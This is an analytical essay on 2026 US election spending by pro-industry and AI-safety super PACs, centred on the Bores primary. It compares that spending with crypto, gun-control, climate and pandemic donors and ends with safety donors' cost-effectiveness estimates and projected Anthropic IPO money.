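With $1 million on each side, the marginal value is 1/4, or 0.25 per extra million. This rate falls as the extra money is spent, so a full extra million would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 67%. With $15 million for Bores and $8.1 million against him, the marginal value is 8.1/23.1², or about 0.015, so another million would have raised his chance of winning by about 1.5 percentage points.

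The formula also implies that the side spending less gains more from each extra dollar. Another $1 million from Leading the Future would have reduced Bores's chance of winning by about 2.8 percentage points. If both sides double their spending, each side's chance of winning stays the same, but each extra dollar changes it half as much.

The model leaves out almost everything else that decides an election. It gives Bores a 65% chance, although observers expected Lasher to win. It also implies that a candidate without super PAC money cannot beat one who has some. A better version would include the support each candidate has from other sources, such as a campaign's own funds, a famous endorsement or a good reputation. Suppose that this support is worth $10 million to each side, an invented figure:

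| Super PAC money for and against | Chance of winning in the simple model | Value of another $1 million in the simple model | Chance with $10 million of other support per side | Value of another $1 million with that support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million and $1 million | 50% | 25 points | 50% | 2.3 points |
| $15 million and $8.1 million | 65% | 1.5 points | 58% | 1.0 point |

In the simple model, an extra million is worth about 16 times as much in the cheap race as in the expensive one. When the model includes other support, the extra million is worth only a little more than twice as much. Money still becomes less valuable as a race gets crowded, but the fall from 0.25 to 0.015 comes largely from the simple model's assumption that other support doesn't matter.

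Another assumption in the formula is that the ratio of spending determines the result, so $20 million against $10 million has the same effect as $2 million against $1 million. The advertising studies instead found that votes roughly follow the difference between the two sides' advertising. If that holds at very high levels of spending, a donor who matches an opponent's advertisements gets about as many votes per dollar as in a race with less advertising. That seems doubtful in Manhattan, where voters must have seen the same messages many times.

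The formula also leaves out effects outside the race, such as its influence on whether a legislator watching from another state sponsors an AI bill. It can't produce a negative value either, so it rules out the possibility that an advertisement makes voters dislike the candidate it is meant to help.

### The move to safe seats

AI groups held back in the general election, although Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had suggested in July that their heaviest spending might be still to come. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

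Sledge attributes the retreat to public anger about AI. The industry may also have had less to gain from close races once both Democrats and Republicans were criticising data centres. Spending on a safe seat can't change who wins, but it may earn goodwill from someone who is certain to be in Congress. Sledge told The Intercept that the industry may be trying to gain a few friends in Congress, since a few members can sometimes stop a regulation. Business donors similarly choose whom to support based on committee seats, although researchers have not tested whether super PAC spending in a safe race gets a donor more meetings.

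South Carolina was the main exception. Two super PACs in the Leading the Future network backed Graham, but she lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Before the vote, Rouhandeh (2026) argued in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that Graham's funding reflected an industry desperate to keep allies rather than any special enthusiasm for AI on her part.

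Public First called the election results a "crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation. The results are weak evidence for this claim, because Democrats won almost everywhere. Democrats took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, including one in Kansas, and NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 of the 435 House seats (Friedman, 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*). A Republican who lost in South Carolina might have lost even if no AI money had been spent.

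Republicans backed by safety money also did badly. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, found that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either side lost. In Alabama's 2nd District, Public First's network spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques in the Republican primary. He then lost the general election in a district that Republicans had redrawn in their own favour, as White (2026) notes in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

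The safety side's clearest success was in Colorado's 8th District. Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, and a smaller super PAC had spent $977,000 in the Democratic primary to help Manny Rutinel, who favours AI regulation. Rutinel won the seat, but it is hard to credit the $600,000 because the national swing also helped Democrats. The primary money may have had more effect, since that swing could not help one Democrat beat another.

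### Did counter-spending cancel the industry's money?

In New York, each side probably offset much of the other's advertising, and a candidate neither had backed won. The race was unusual because the networks had not fought directly anywhere else until late June, and they mostly avoided each other afterwards. In North Carolina's 1st District, the two sides spent on the same candidate, but in different elections months apart. Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win the Republican primary, and the Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Buckhout in the general election, which the Democrat won.

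Money that only offsets the other side's spending is not necessarily wasted. If safety donors had stayed out of New York, Leading the Future could have run $8.1 million of attacks with little organised reply, and Bores might have finished far behind. But the safety side spent more than twice as much as the industry. If the goal was to offset the attacks, the first $8 million probably achieved most of that, and the last $10 million needed another justification, such as a real chance of winning the seat.

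### Did it stop the industry from frightening politicians?

Leading the Future wanted other politicians to see what happened to Bores. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that the industry's network was partly warning politicians that they will become targets if they push for regulation without the industry's input, while Public First was partly signaling that those politicians will have support.

The industry's threat seems to have weakened. An unnamed person familiar with Leading the Future's plans told Politico that the group was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way, and its later spending is consistent with this. Sledge observed general election candidates competing to look more supportive of AI safety. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and later won a state Senate seat. He had campaigned against AI super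 PAC money, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

Safety donors deserve only part of the credit. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the White House became more interested in regulating advanced models and OpenAI began to support stricter rules, so Leading the Future may have had less reason to attack. Public opinion was also moving against it. Several people who say the threat collapsed, including Carson and Calvin, work for groups that wanted it to collapse.

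Bores lost the primary. A cautious legislator could conclude that writing an AI safety law attracts $8 million in attack ads, and that help from safety donors does not guarantee a seat. Another might notice that the ads made a little-known assemblyman famous. A survey of legislators or their staff, before and after the primary, could have shown which lesson was more common.

If the industry's threat has weakened, spending more to counter it will achieve less. Politicians now know that safety donors can match the industry, so showing it again on the same scale would add little unless the industry starts attacking again. It has enough money left to do so.

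### Do voters punish AI money?

Supporters of Bores say the attacks helped his campaign. Calvin told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future became involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) also concludes that Bores gained support after the attacks, and that the crypto industry's method does not work for AI.

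The timing partly supports this view. Weigel reported in November 2025, before most of the advertising, that being the first target had already boosted Bores's campaign. But his rise over the following months coincided with at least $18 million of favourable advertising, which could explain much of the rise without any backlash. The attacks may also have helped him by making him better known, whoever paid for them. Bird and Peress found that even attacks can help a little-known candidate in presidential primaries.

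If Bores gained because an attack made him famous, safety donors' own advertisements carry no special risk. But if voters dislike money from AI companies in general, advertisements from a network that Anthropic helps to fund could put them off too. Lasher's speech shows how easily an opponent can treat both networks as "AI companies". An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by showing voters the same advertisement with randomly assigned sponsors.

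Both networks behaved as if they wanted to avoid such a reaction. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video advertising campaigns and found that they often did not mention AI. Leading the Future's network praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA" and a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also changed their tone about Trump to suit their audience. The Texas Tribune (2026) counted $2.8 million in support for at least seven Texas candidates from AI-linked super PACs with names unrelated to AI, such as Defending Our Values.

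### Did AI money make candidates avoid the subject?

The super PACs avoided talking about AI, but many candidates talked about it openly. Lasher and Andrews both criticised the industry's money, and Democrats across the country ran ads against data centres. Some candidates were more careful. When a primary challenger made a proposed data centre a central issue, Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, stressed the value of data centres to national security and the right of local communities to a say over water. He neither attacked nor fully embraced the project, and he won. His position looks like an ordinary response to a divided electorate, and there is little sign that super PAC money caused it.

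Safety donors may still lose something when their advertisements don't mention AI. If a candidate wins after a campaign about Trump or the cost of living, the winner's colleagues have no reason to think that voters wanted AI safeguards. The winner knows who paid and may be grateful, so donors can still gain access. But the advertisements don't make AI a more prominent issue, which Carson claimed the fight over Bores did. After losing, Bores also told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

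### Undisclosed donors on the safety side

Public First Action gave its super PACs $24.3 million by the end of the campaign without naming its donors, far more than the $5.5 million that Transformer had traced. Koltai found that $15.4 million went to its Democratic super PAC, $7.9 million to its Republican one and $1 million to its bipartisan one. Anthropic's gifts could not be used for elections, so the money must have come from other donors, whom the filings do not name.

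When Transformer criticised the practice of passing money to super PACs through nonprofits, Public First Action was the only AI-focused nonprofit doing it, while Leading the Future named all the donors to its main super PAC. However, Perplexity, an AI company barred from funding federal campaigns because it works for the government, had given Leading the Future $100,000 through a legally separate company. Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny.

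Transformer also raised a problem with DREAM NYC, a New York super PAC. A government accountability group said the PAC's close ties to the Bores campaign raised concerns about illegal coordination. The allegation does not show that anyone broke the law, but an opponent could use it against a movement that asks AI companies to be open about their own conduct.

Anonymity lets employees of OpenAI or Google support AI regulation without their employers knowing, and it leaves opponents without a list of rich donors to attack. But it also makes it harder for politicians to judge whether the money comes from people worried about catastrophe or from investors in a company that would gain from the rules. If legislators listen to safety donors partly because those donors seem to have no financial stake, anonymity gives them less reason to listen.

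## How did money fare in other causes as public concern rose?

AI super PACs have been through only one full election, so nobody can yet see how their money affects legislation over several years. Donors in cryptocurrency, gun control, climate change and pandemic preparedness have longer records.

### Cryptocurrency

Fairshake, the crypto network whose method Leading the Future copied, started in late 2023 with money mainly from the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and from Andreessen Horowitz. Crypto committees spent more than $134 million on federal races in 2024, according to the Center for Political Accountability's *Compounding Risk* (2026). Citation Needed notes that Fairshake's advertisements typically don't mention crypto, which suggests the network did not expect the subject to win votes.

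*Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* (Mueller, 2025) describes the most prominent races. Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, although she had taken no real position on crypto. It also spent $40 million to help Bernie Moreno defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry who chaired the banking committee.

Brown lost by about 206,000 votes. Sides and colleagues estimate that each additional vote in a Senate race costs $200. At that rate, $40 million would add about 200,000 votes, so crypto money could have come close to deciding the result. The real effect was probably smaller, because super PACs pay more than candidates for airtime and both sides were already advertising heavily in Ohio. Trump also won the state by 11 points on the same day.

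Fairshake's other wins are also hard to credit to its money. Mueller found that AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobby, or its employees also spent money in 61 of the 65 races that Fairshake entered. People inside Fairshake said it sometimes followed AIPAC into races it expected to win, but Fairshake denies this.

Legislation favourable to crypto did follow. In July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which set rules for stablecoins, crypto tokens designed to hold the value of a dollar. The House also passed the Clarity Act, a broader bill that would give most crypto oversight to the smaller of two federal regulators. *Move Fast and Break Everything* (Ferguson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the votes of 212 House Democrats with the crypto money each received, including super PAC spending on their behalf. Of these Democrats, 102 voted for GENIUS and 78 for Clarity.

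Each extra $1,000 a member received was associated with 0.2% higher odds of voting for GENIUS. At that rate, an extra $100,000 would raise a wavering member's chance of voting yes from 50% to about 55%. But more than half of the Democrats had received less than $10,000, and even $10,000 would raise that chance by only half a percentage point. Members who were more conservative, or whose districts had more high earners, were also more likely to vote yes. Even if the link between money and votes is entirely causal, the money members received explains few of the 102 votes.

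Fear could explain more of these votes, since a Democrat who had received nothing might still have worried about being defeated as Brown was. But much of the support came before most of the spending. In May 2024, six months before Brown's defeat, 71 House Democrats voted for a forerunner of the Clarity Act, only seven fewer than voted for Clarity in 2025. That same month, the Senate voted 60 to 38 to overturn a rule the industry disliked, according to Fortune (2024). Fairshake had already helped beat Porter by then, though, so some legislators may already have been afraid.

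Crypto also had help that its donors did not fully control. Trump had turned from a sceptic into a champion of the industry, and Ferguson and colleagues report that banks did not fight the GENIUS Act hard, partly because it appeared to ban interest on stablecoins. The money probably helped win over Trump and some legislators, but nobody has separated its effect from that of weak opposition.

Those opponents were stronger by 2026. Long (2026) reported in May that bank trade groups had campaigned against Clarity's terms on stablecoin rewards. Democrats objected to the Trump family's profits from crypto. On 15 September the Senate voted 49 to 50 on a motion to take up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed (EconoTimes, *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules*, 2026). Eighteen Senate Democrats had voted for GENIUS the year before, but none voted to advance Clarity.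 Even Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who was running for re-election in a closely divided state, voted no (Davis-Diver, *The Big Crypto Whiff*, 2026). Three Republicans also opposed it, citing the effect on community banks. The industry had spent $206 million on the midterms by then.

The defeat may not be final. GENIUS also failed its first procedural vote in the Senate and passed a few weeks later, after its sponsors revised it. In mid-November, Clarity's supporters were still looking for a way to pass it (Daodu, 2026, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*).

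In November, Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat. Crypto groups spent $64 million to stop him, by White's count, but he won. Like Levitt's rematches, the two Ohio races hold one candidate constant, but Brown faced a different opponent in a much better year for Democrats. Lang and Price (2026), in *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*, also report that some progressive candidates successfully attacked primary opponents over their ties to the crypto industry.

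### Gun control before and after Parkland

Gun-control donors worked on an issue that voters knew well, and most voters shared their support for background checks on gun buyers. But they faced the National Rifle Association (NRA), one of the most feared lobbies in Washington. Everytown for Gun Safety, which Michael Bloomberg co-founded, had mixed results before 2018. In 2016 it backed ballot measures in Nevada and Maine to require background checks on private gun sales. Nevada's passed by less than one percentage point, and Maine's failed. Nevada officials then said they could not enforce the new law, and it took effect only after Democrats won the governorship and the legislature rewrote it.

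On 14 February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. Within a month Florida's Republican legislature and governor raised the minimum age for buying any gun to 21 and passed a "red flag" law, which lets a court temporarily take guns from someone it considers dangerous. Five states had such laws before the shooting, and 19 had them by 2022. The shooting and the protests by surviving students explain Florida's changes better than donations do, since the state's Republicans had little to fear from gun-control donors.

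Donors increased their spending while attention was high. *Gun Control Groups Eclipse NRA in Election Spending* (Hakim and Shorey) reports that the gun-control groups Everytown and Giffords spent at least $37 million on the 2018 state and federal elections, compared with at least $20 million for the NRA. The NRA's spending had fallen sharply. The two gun-control groups' candidates won four of the six House races where the groups spent most, The Trace found. Democrats gained about 40 House seats that year, so some of these candidates would have won anyway. The NRA's side did well in the Senate, where its winners included Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2018).

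The more useful finding for donors may be that pro-gun voters did not turn out overwhelmingly in close races where both sides of the gun debate were active (The Trace, 2018). Candidates had long avoided gun control because they feared that gun owners would turn out in large numbers against them. Other politicians could learn from this result even where gun-control groups had spent nothing.

Congress moved much more slowly than the states. The new House passed a bill to expand background checks in February 2019, but the Senate never voted on it. In June 2022, a month after mass shootings in Buffalo, New York, and Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act with the votes of 15 Republican senators. It was the most significant federal gun law in almost 30 years, but it was narrower than the House bill. It required closer checks on buyers under 21 and gave states money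 for measures such as red flag laws, but it did not mandate checks on all private sales.

A new shooting prompted this law, as one had in Florida. Years of donations may have helped by keeping lobbyists, volunteers and draft bills ready for such a moment, though nobody has measured how much they helped. The NRA had also weakened itself through financial scandals and a failed bankruptcy filing, so donors can't claim all the credit for the weaker opposition.

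Public attention can also help the side with less popular policies. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin studied state legislatures over 25 years and found that a mass shooting led to about 15% more gun bills the following year. In Republican-controlled legislatures, though, the extra laws that passed tended to loosen gun restrictions. An AI disaster could similarly lead one legislature to require safety tests and another to subsidise AI for cyber defence.

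### Climate change

Tom Steyer, a former hedge fund manager, was the largest disclosed donor in the 2014 elections. He spent about $74 million, nearly all of it through a group called NextGen Climate Action. According to Reuters' *Billionaire to Target 7 Midterm Candidates Who Get Climate Change*, the group planned to use climate as a "wedge issue" in seven states, to raise turnout and to make rejecting climate science politically damaging. Unlike Fairshake, Steyer was trying to make the issue more prominent as well as elect allies.

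NextGen's candidates won three of the seven main races, according to The New Republic's *Tom Steyer* (2014). Republicans took control of the Senate. Analysts doubted that climate change had driven voters to the polls even in the states where Steyer's candidates won, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tom Steyer was biggest of mega-donors, analysis shows* (2014). Steyer's allies called the campaign the start of a years-long effort.

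Concern rose over those years, but mostly among Democrats. In Pew's polls, about three in ten Americans wanted the government to make climate change a top priority in 2014, and about half did in 2020. By then nearly eight in ten Democrats wanted this, compared with about two in ten Republicans. Steyer was funding a cause in line with Democratic voters' views and increasingly at odds with Republican voters' views, so his money had little chance of changing Republican legislators' votes.

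In August 2022 the Senate passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which included about $370 billion for clean energy and climate programmes. Every Republican voted no, and the vice-president broke a 50–50 tie. Because one vote decided the outcome, money that had helped elect any of the 50 supporting senators years earlier could have mattered a great deal.

Two of the 50 were Senate candidates NextGen had supported in 2014, Gary Peters of Michigan and Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire. Peters won by 13 points, far more than advertising could explain, but Shaheen won by about 3. By Sides and colleagues' estimates, closing a gap of that size takes a lead of roughly 3,000 to 4,000 advertisements. NextGen was one of several large spenders in New Hampshire, so it probably did not decide the race alone, but even a small chance that it did would be valuable. A tally of wins and losses made the day after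 the 2014 election could not have included that value.

The law was also vulnerable because only Democrats had supported it. In July 2025 a Republican Congress ended many of its tax credits early, with no Democratic votes.

Two state ballot measures in 2018 show how much organised opposition can matter. NextGen backed nearly identical proposals in Arizona and Nevada to require utilities to get half their electricity from renewable sources by 2030. In Arizona, the parent company of the largest utility spent more than $30 million against the measure, and only 31% of voters supported it. Nevada's main utility did not campaign against the measure, and 59% supported it. Nevada was somewhat more Democratic, and Arizona's ballot included a warning that the rule would apply regardless of cost. These differences may explain some, but hardly all, of the 28-point gap.

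### Pandemic preparedness and the Flynn campaign

The donor in the fourth case had the most in common with AI safety donors. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the crypto exchange FTX, belonged to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and includes many AI safety donors. In 2022 he financed Protect Our Future, a super PAC whose stated aim was to prevent pandemics. It spent $11.4 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a political newcomer, in the Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon. No single committee had ever spent so much on a candidate in a House primary, according to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn* (2022).

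Flynn came second in a field of nine with about 19% of the vote, half the share of the winner, state legislator Andrea Salinas. Spending on his behalf totaled about $14 million, or more than $1,200 per vote, according to Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire’s Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022). The marginal cost per vote was probably much higher than this average, because the first advertisements introduced a man few voters had heard of, while later ones reached people who had already seen many.

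The money became a main subject of the campaign. Flynn's rivals complained that outsiders were propping up someone with less government experience than four women in the race, according to OPB's *Andrea Salinas wins Democratic primary for new Oregon congressional district* (2022). Voters and reporters wondered what a crypto billionaire wanted from the district. A second super PAC, set up to support Asian Americans in politics, spent $846,000 on Flynn, who is white. Voters learnt only after the primary that Protect Our Future had supplied the money. In the last days of the campaign, Protect Our Future also spent $813,000 on ads attacking Salinas, the first negative ads it had run in any race.

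Flynn might have done worse with less money. He was a newcomer with few local ties, and without the advertisements he might have won only a few per cent of the vote. Willamette Week also blamed his campaigning. He never tried to meet the mayor of Salem, the district's largest city, and he alienated environmentalists. The result is better evidence that advertising cannot replace local support than that voters punish big donors.

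Flynn's campaign is also poor evidence about how voters saw pandemic preparedness. By the spring of 2022, Americans were tired of Covid-19 and paying less attention to pandemics. The early advertisements praised Flynn's support for older people and his commitment to public service (OPB, 2022), so the campaign never tested whether his main cause could win votes.

Congress never approved the tens of billions of dollars that President Biden had requested for preparedness. In December 2022 it passed a smaller law that created a White House pandemic office, but there is no sign that spending on Flynn contributed to it. By then FTX had collapsed, and prosecutors had charged Bankman-Fried with fraud and campaign finance offences. The cause lost its biggest political donor within weeks, and recipients had to decide whether to return the money. Safety groups that depend on a few people whose wealth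 is in AI shares face a milder version of this risk.

### What the cases have in common

Crypto appears twice in the table because its circumstances changed so much between 2025 and 2026.

| Case | Salience | Did donors want what voters wanted? | Organised opposition | Election result | Policy result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto, 2024–25 | Low | Most voters had no clear view | Weak | Porter and Brown lost | GENIUS became law |
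| Crypto, 2026 | Higher, largely because of Trump and the industry's own spending | Less than before, especially among Democrats | Banks and Senate Democrats | Brown won; about half of Fairshake's money backed losers | The Senate blocked Clarity |
| Guns, 2018–22 | High after shootings | Yes, on background checks | Strong, then weaker | Most favoured House candidates won in a Democratic year | Many state laws and one modest federal law |
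| Climate, 2014–22 | Low, then higher among Democrats | Increasingly only Democrats | Strong | Three wins in seven main races | A large law in 2022, partly undone in 2025 |
| Pandemics, 2022 | Falling | Probably, but the campaign did not test it | Little against the cause, much against the donor | Flynn lost by two to one | No large programme |

Money's success is most clearly linked to whether it faced organised opposition. The two best comparisons are within a single cause, where more stays the same, and both fit this pattern. NextGen won where the utility stayed out and lost where it fought. The crypto industry got a bill passed that banks tolerated, but not one they opposed. Safety donors already face organised opponents, so the early success of crypto money is a poor guide to what they can expect. These comparisons also suggest that negotiating with a potential opponent can be worth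 more than outspending one. The sponsors of the GENIUS Act, for example, gained a lot from a provision that reassured the banks.

The effect of salience is harder to interpret. Salience seems to have helped gun-control donors, whose aims were popular, and hurt the crypto industry. This fits the pattern in the study of the copyright bills. But the salience of gun control rose because of events that no donor controlled, and Steyer's direct attempt to raise salience in 2014 had achieved little by election day. Donors who expect public concern to surge may do better to fund people and draft laws in advance than to spend money trying to cause the surge.

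Donors did not always get the laws they wanted, even when most voters agreed with them. Most Americans supported background checks on all gun sales throughout this period, but Congress still did not require them. A national majority has little effect when a bill needs votes from legislators who answer to one party's voters. Republicans and Democrats are still about equally concerned about AI, an advantage that climate donors lost. If data centres make AI regulation a Democratic cause, safety money could help elect more supporters but win fewer of the Republican votes that a lasting law needs.

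Four hand-picked cases cannot establish a general rule. Even if each of the three features could only be high or low, there would be eight combinations, and four cases could cover at most half of them. The features also changed together. Crypto gained attention, opponents and an unpopular presidential ally at about the same time, so we can't tell which of them stopped Clarity. And people remember these campaigns because they were large or dramatic, so the list would miss a donor who quietly paid for the drafting of one useful clause.

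AI also differs from all four causes. Leading AI companies or their executives fund opposing networks, whereas the NRA never faced a network funded by a large gun maker. Many voters who want AI regulated have different aims from safety donors, while the people who marched after Parkland wanted the gun laws that Bloomberg was paying to promote. AI also changes much faster than guns or power stations. Gun-control groups' draft laws were still useful four years after Parkland, but a safety group's rules for testing AI models could be out of date before Congress was ready to pass them.

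## What do safety donors think another dollar buys, and how much money is coming?

Some safety donors publish estimates of what their money will achieve, which few political donors do. Eric Neyman researches donation opportunities for people worried about AI. On 20 October 2025, the day Alex Bores announced his campaign for Congress, Neyman urged readers to give the legal maximum of $7,000 (Neyman 2025, *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*). He estimated that every extra $85,000 donated that day would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point.

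### From a gift to a seat

The estimate starts with the chance that Bores would narrowly lose, because extra votes matter only in that case. In a simple version, the winner's lead is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 points, so the chance of a lead under one point is 1 in 30. Neyman gave Bores a two-in-three chance of being in the top two of such a close race, and a one-in-two chance of then losing. Multiplying these gives 1 in 90, or 1.1%. A more detailed model gave 1.45%, or 1.6% for a loss by fewer than 1,000 of an expected 90,000 votes.

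| Step | Neyman's figure | Cost of one more percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 extra votes at $300 each, for a 1.6-point gain | $300,000 | $190,000 |
| Launch-day money is worth more than money given in 2026 | 2.5 times as much | $75,000 |
| Opponents spend more in response | 10% less value | $85,000 |

Launch-day donations count for more because campaigns announce their first-day totals, and a large total attracts endorsements and discourages rivals. Neyman got the figure of $300 per vote by tripling a rule of thumb of $100 for a typical primary, because the district was expensive and campaigns there were already well funded. Neyman admitted having no good source for the $100, but $300 falls within the range that Sides and colleagues found for advertising in larger races.

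In *Epistemic Spot Check*, Dickens (2025) rebuilt the model with ranges instead of single numbers. The middle half of the results ran from $36,000 to $380,000 per percentage point, compared with Neyman's $40,000 to $170,000. Most of the extra uncertainty came from the cost of a vote. Dickens also thought the 10% allowance for opponents' spending was too low.

Neyman lowered the estimate two months before the primary, in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026). In October, a $3,500 gift would have bought about 12 votes and, with the launch-day bonus, added about 0.04 percentage points to Bores's chance of winning. By April, it would have bought about five votes and added a little over 0.01 percentage points. The launch-day bonus no longer applied, and outside groups had spent far more than Neyman expected, which made each additional ad less valuable. A closer race partly offset the drop.

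Neyman never put Bores's chance of winning above 30%, so the defeat doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. The model assumed that the industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, might spend about $2 million if Bores's fundraising drew it into the race, but it spent $8.1 million. Neyman believes the attacks helped Bores by bringing him favourable press coverage, so the larger response did not necessarily do more harm.

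### From a seat to a safer future

Winning a seat is useful to a safety donor only if it reduces the risk from AI. Neyman estimated this by multiplying four guesses:

- Wise rather than unwise decisions by the US government would lower the risk of existential catastrophe by 5 percentage points.
- Congress accounts for 10% of the government's influence on that risk.
- Having Bores in Congress would make Congress 2% better on AI.
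- Bores might later hold a higher office, such as a cabinet post, which doubles the total.

By this estimate, winning one seat would lower the risk by 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000. If raising a candidate's chance of winning by one percentage point costs $85,000, a seat costs $8.5 million at the same rate. Lowering the risk by a full percentage point would then take 50 seats, or $425 million.

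Zach Stein-Perlman, who works with Neyman, judges opportunities against a maximum price of this kind. Stein-Perlman's limit for improving the future by 1% is roughly $700 million for direct political gifts and $3 billion for tax-deductible charities. A 1% improvement is about as good as a one-percentage-point fall in the chance that humanity loses its future altogether. A $7,000 political gift that just meets the limit improves the future by one part in ten million. The higher limit for charities suggests that they already have more money, relative to their good uses for it, than political efforts do.

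Launch-day gifts to Bores easily met Stein-Perlman's standard, at $425 million. By April the cost had risen to about $1.5 billion, if a win was still worth what Neyman had assumed in October. Neyman thought a win had become more valuable, because Bores would enter Congress as House Democrats' leading voice on AI and his victory would make Leading the Future look weak, but gave no new figure. A gift in April would have met the standard only if a win was worth about twice the October value.

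These numbers could be very wrong. If each of the four guesses is typically off by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of nine. The guess about Congress should also compare Bores with whoever would otherwise win, such as Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same AI safety law. Donors who choose the opportunity with the highest estimate out of many will tend to choose one that has been overestimated.

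An estimate made by multiplying positive guesses is always positive, so it cannot show that a gift does harm. One commenter on Neyman's post worried that Bores would oppose a ban on developing the most advanced systems because he is enthusiastic about AI innovation. For a donor who thinks only a ban would work, electing Bores might be worse than electing an average Democrat.

### Why donors can be scarcer than dollars

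Stein-Perlman says a donor's first $50,000 or so each year is worth substantially more than the rest, because it can go directly to about seven candidates, who can each legally accept only $7,000 from one person. To spend more on a candidate, a wealthy donor has to use a super PAC. Neyman values super PAC spending at only about a quarter as much as early direct gifts, partly because it does less to show other politicians that the candidate has support. Early in a race, a campaign should therefore prefer $1 million from 143 donors who each give the maximum to $1 million that one billionaire spends through a super PAC.

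The second half of the $7,000 can be a particular bargain. It is reserved for the general election, so a candidate who loses the primary must return it, but until then it counts towards the campaign's published total. Neyman put the chance of a refund from Bores at 80% and estimated that the second $3,500 was more than twice as valuable as the first.

Only citizens and permanent residents may give, and their names become public. Neyman suspected that the Trump administration was rejecting some job applicants who had donated to Democrats, and advised people with a realistic chance of an important federal job to consider not giving. One commenter on Neyman's post said that hardly anyone looks up donations, while another had heard from people in government that the administration was checking. If donating does hurt applicants' chances, some of the people who know most about AI policy have an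 especially strong reason not to give.

Large funders can't easily fill the gap. In *My working group on the best donation opportunities*, an account of the project with Stein-Perlman, Neyman explains that established organisations vet grants slowly and avoid recommending particular candidates, partly for legal reasons.

### When one gift replaces another

Suppose an adviser plans to raise $1 million for a campaign and then stop. If enough donors are willing, one more $7,000 gift does not increase the total, but frees another donor to give $7,000 to the adviser's next recommendation. The new donor has in effect paid for the last thing on the adviser's list, even though the money went to the first. Stein-Perlman therefore thinks donors who ask which recommendation is best at the margin are usually asking the wrong question.

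The argument fails when there are too few eligible donors to reach the target, since each gift then adds to the total. It also fails if the replaced donor doesn't donate the money elsewhere. It is less reassuring to donors whose priorities differ from the adviser's. For example, someone who wants a pause in AI development may not want to fund the adviser's next choice.

Some donors complained that advisers did not tell them when a campaign had enough money. Late on the first day of a fundraiser, one small donor was asked to press another person to give, and did so. The donor learnt only afterwards that whoever made the request already knew that the fundraiser had gone extremely well and that further gifts were worth much less. Another commenter asked why Neyman had not followed the public appeals for Bores and Scott Wiener with a notice that they had enough.

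Neyman and Stein-Perlman replied that they set a target for most fundraisers and stop recommending each one once it reaches the target. They consider a few so good that they never expect to find enough donors for them. This policy is reasonable for private advice, but readers of a public appeal don't see the target. In April, Neyman told readers in an update that a donation would win fewer votes than before, but many had already given by then.

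### How much money is coming?

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports an estimate that the company and its employees have committed $156 billion in shares to charity, valued at about $95 each. This includes a fund that holds 5% of the company, about $23 billion in employees' pledges and $53 billion in matching shares from Anthropic. The seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but these pledges are not legally binding.

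Very little of the $156 billion is likely to reach election campaigns, because charities are legally barred from taking part in them. Anthropic's matching scheme also makes charity more attractive relative to politics, because it adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, turning $1 into $4. On Stein-Perlman's figures, another $4 to charity achieves almost as much as another $1 to politics, even before charity's tax advantages. For these employees, the best political use of money may be the capped gifts to candidates, with most of the rest going to charity.

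Political money is more likely to come from shares that people have not pledged. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) found that directors and current and former staff, excluding the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. These were worth $26 billion at the offer price. The founders' unpledged 20% was worth another $28 billion. A rough calculation shows how much could go to politics from this combined $54 billion, ignoring tax:

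| Share that goes to politics | Amount |
|---|---|
| 0.05%, the share of pay that top executives gave in 2000 | $27 million |
| 1% | $540 million |
| 5% | $2.7 billion |

AI super PACs spent about $79 million in total on the 2026 federal races. The lowest figure in the table is probably too low, since donors other than Anthropic had already given Public First Action roughly $60 million by the end of June. A few hundred million dollars by the 2028 elections seems plausible, but nobody knows how many of the newly rich care about politics, or how many of those would put safety first. The $54 billion also leaves out staff shares still locked up on the first day, and any further gifts from Anthropic itself.

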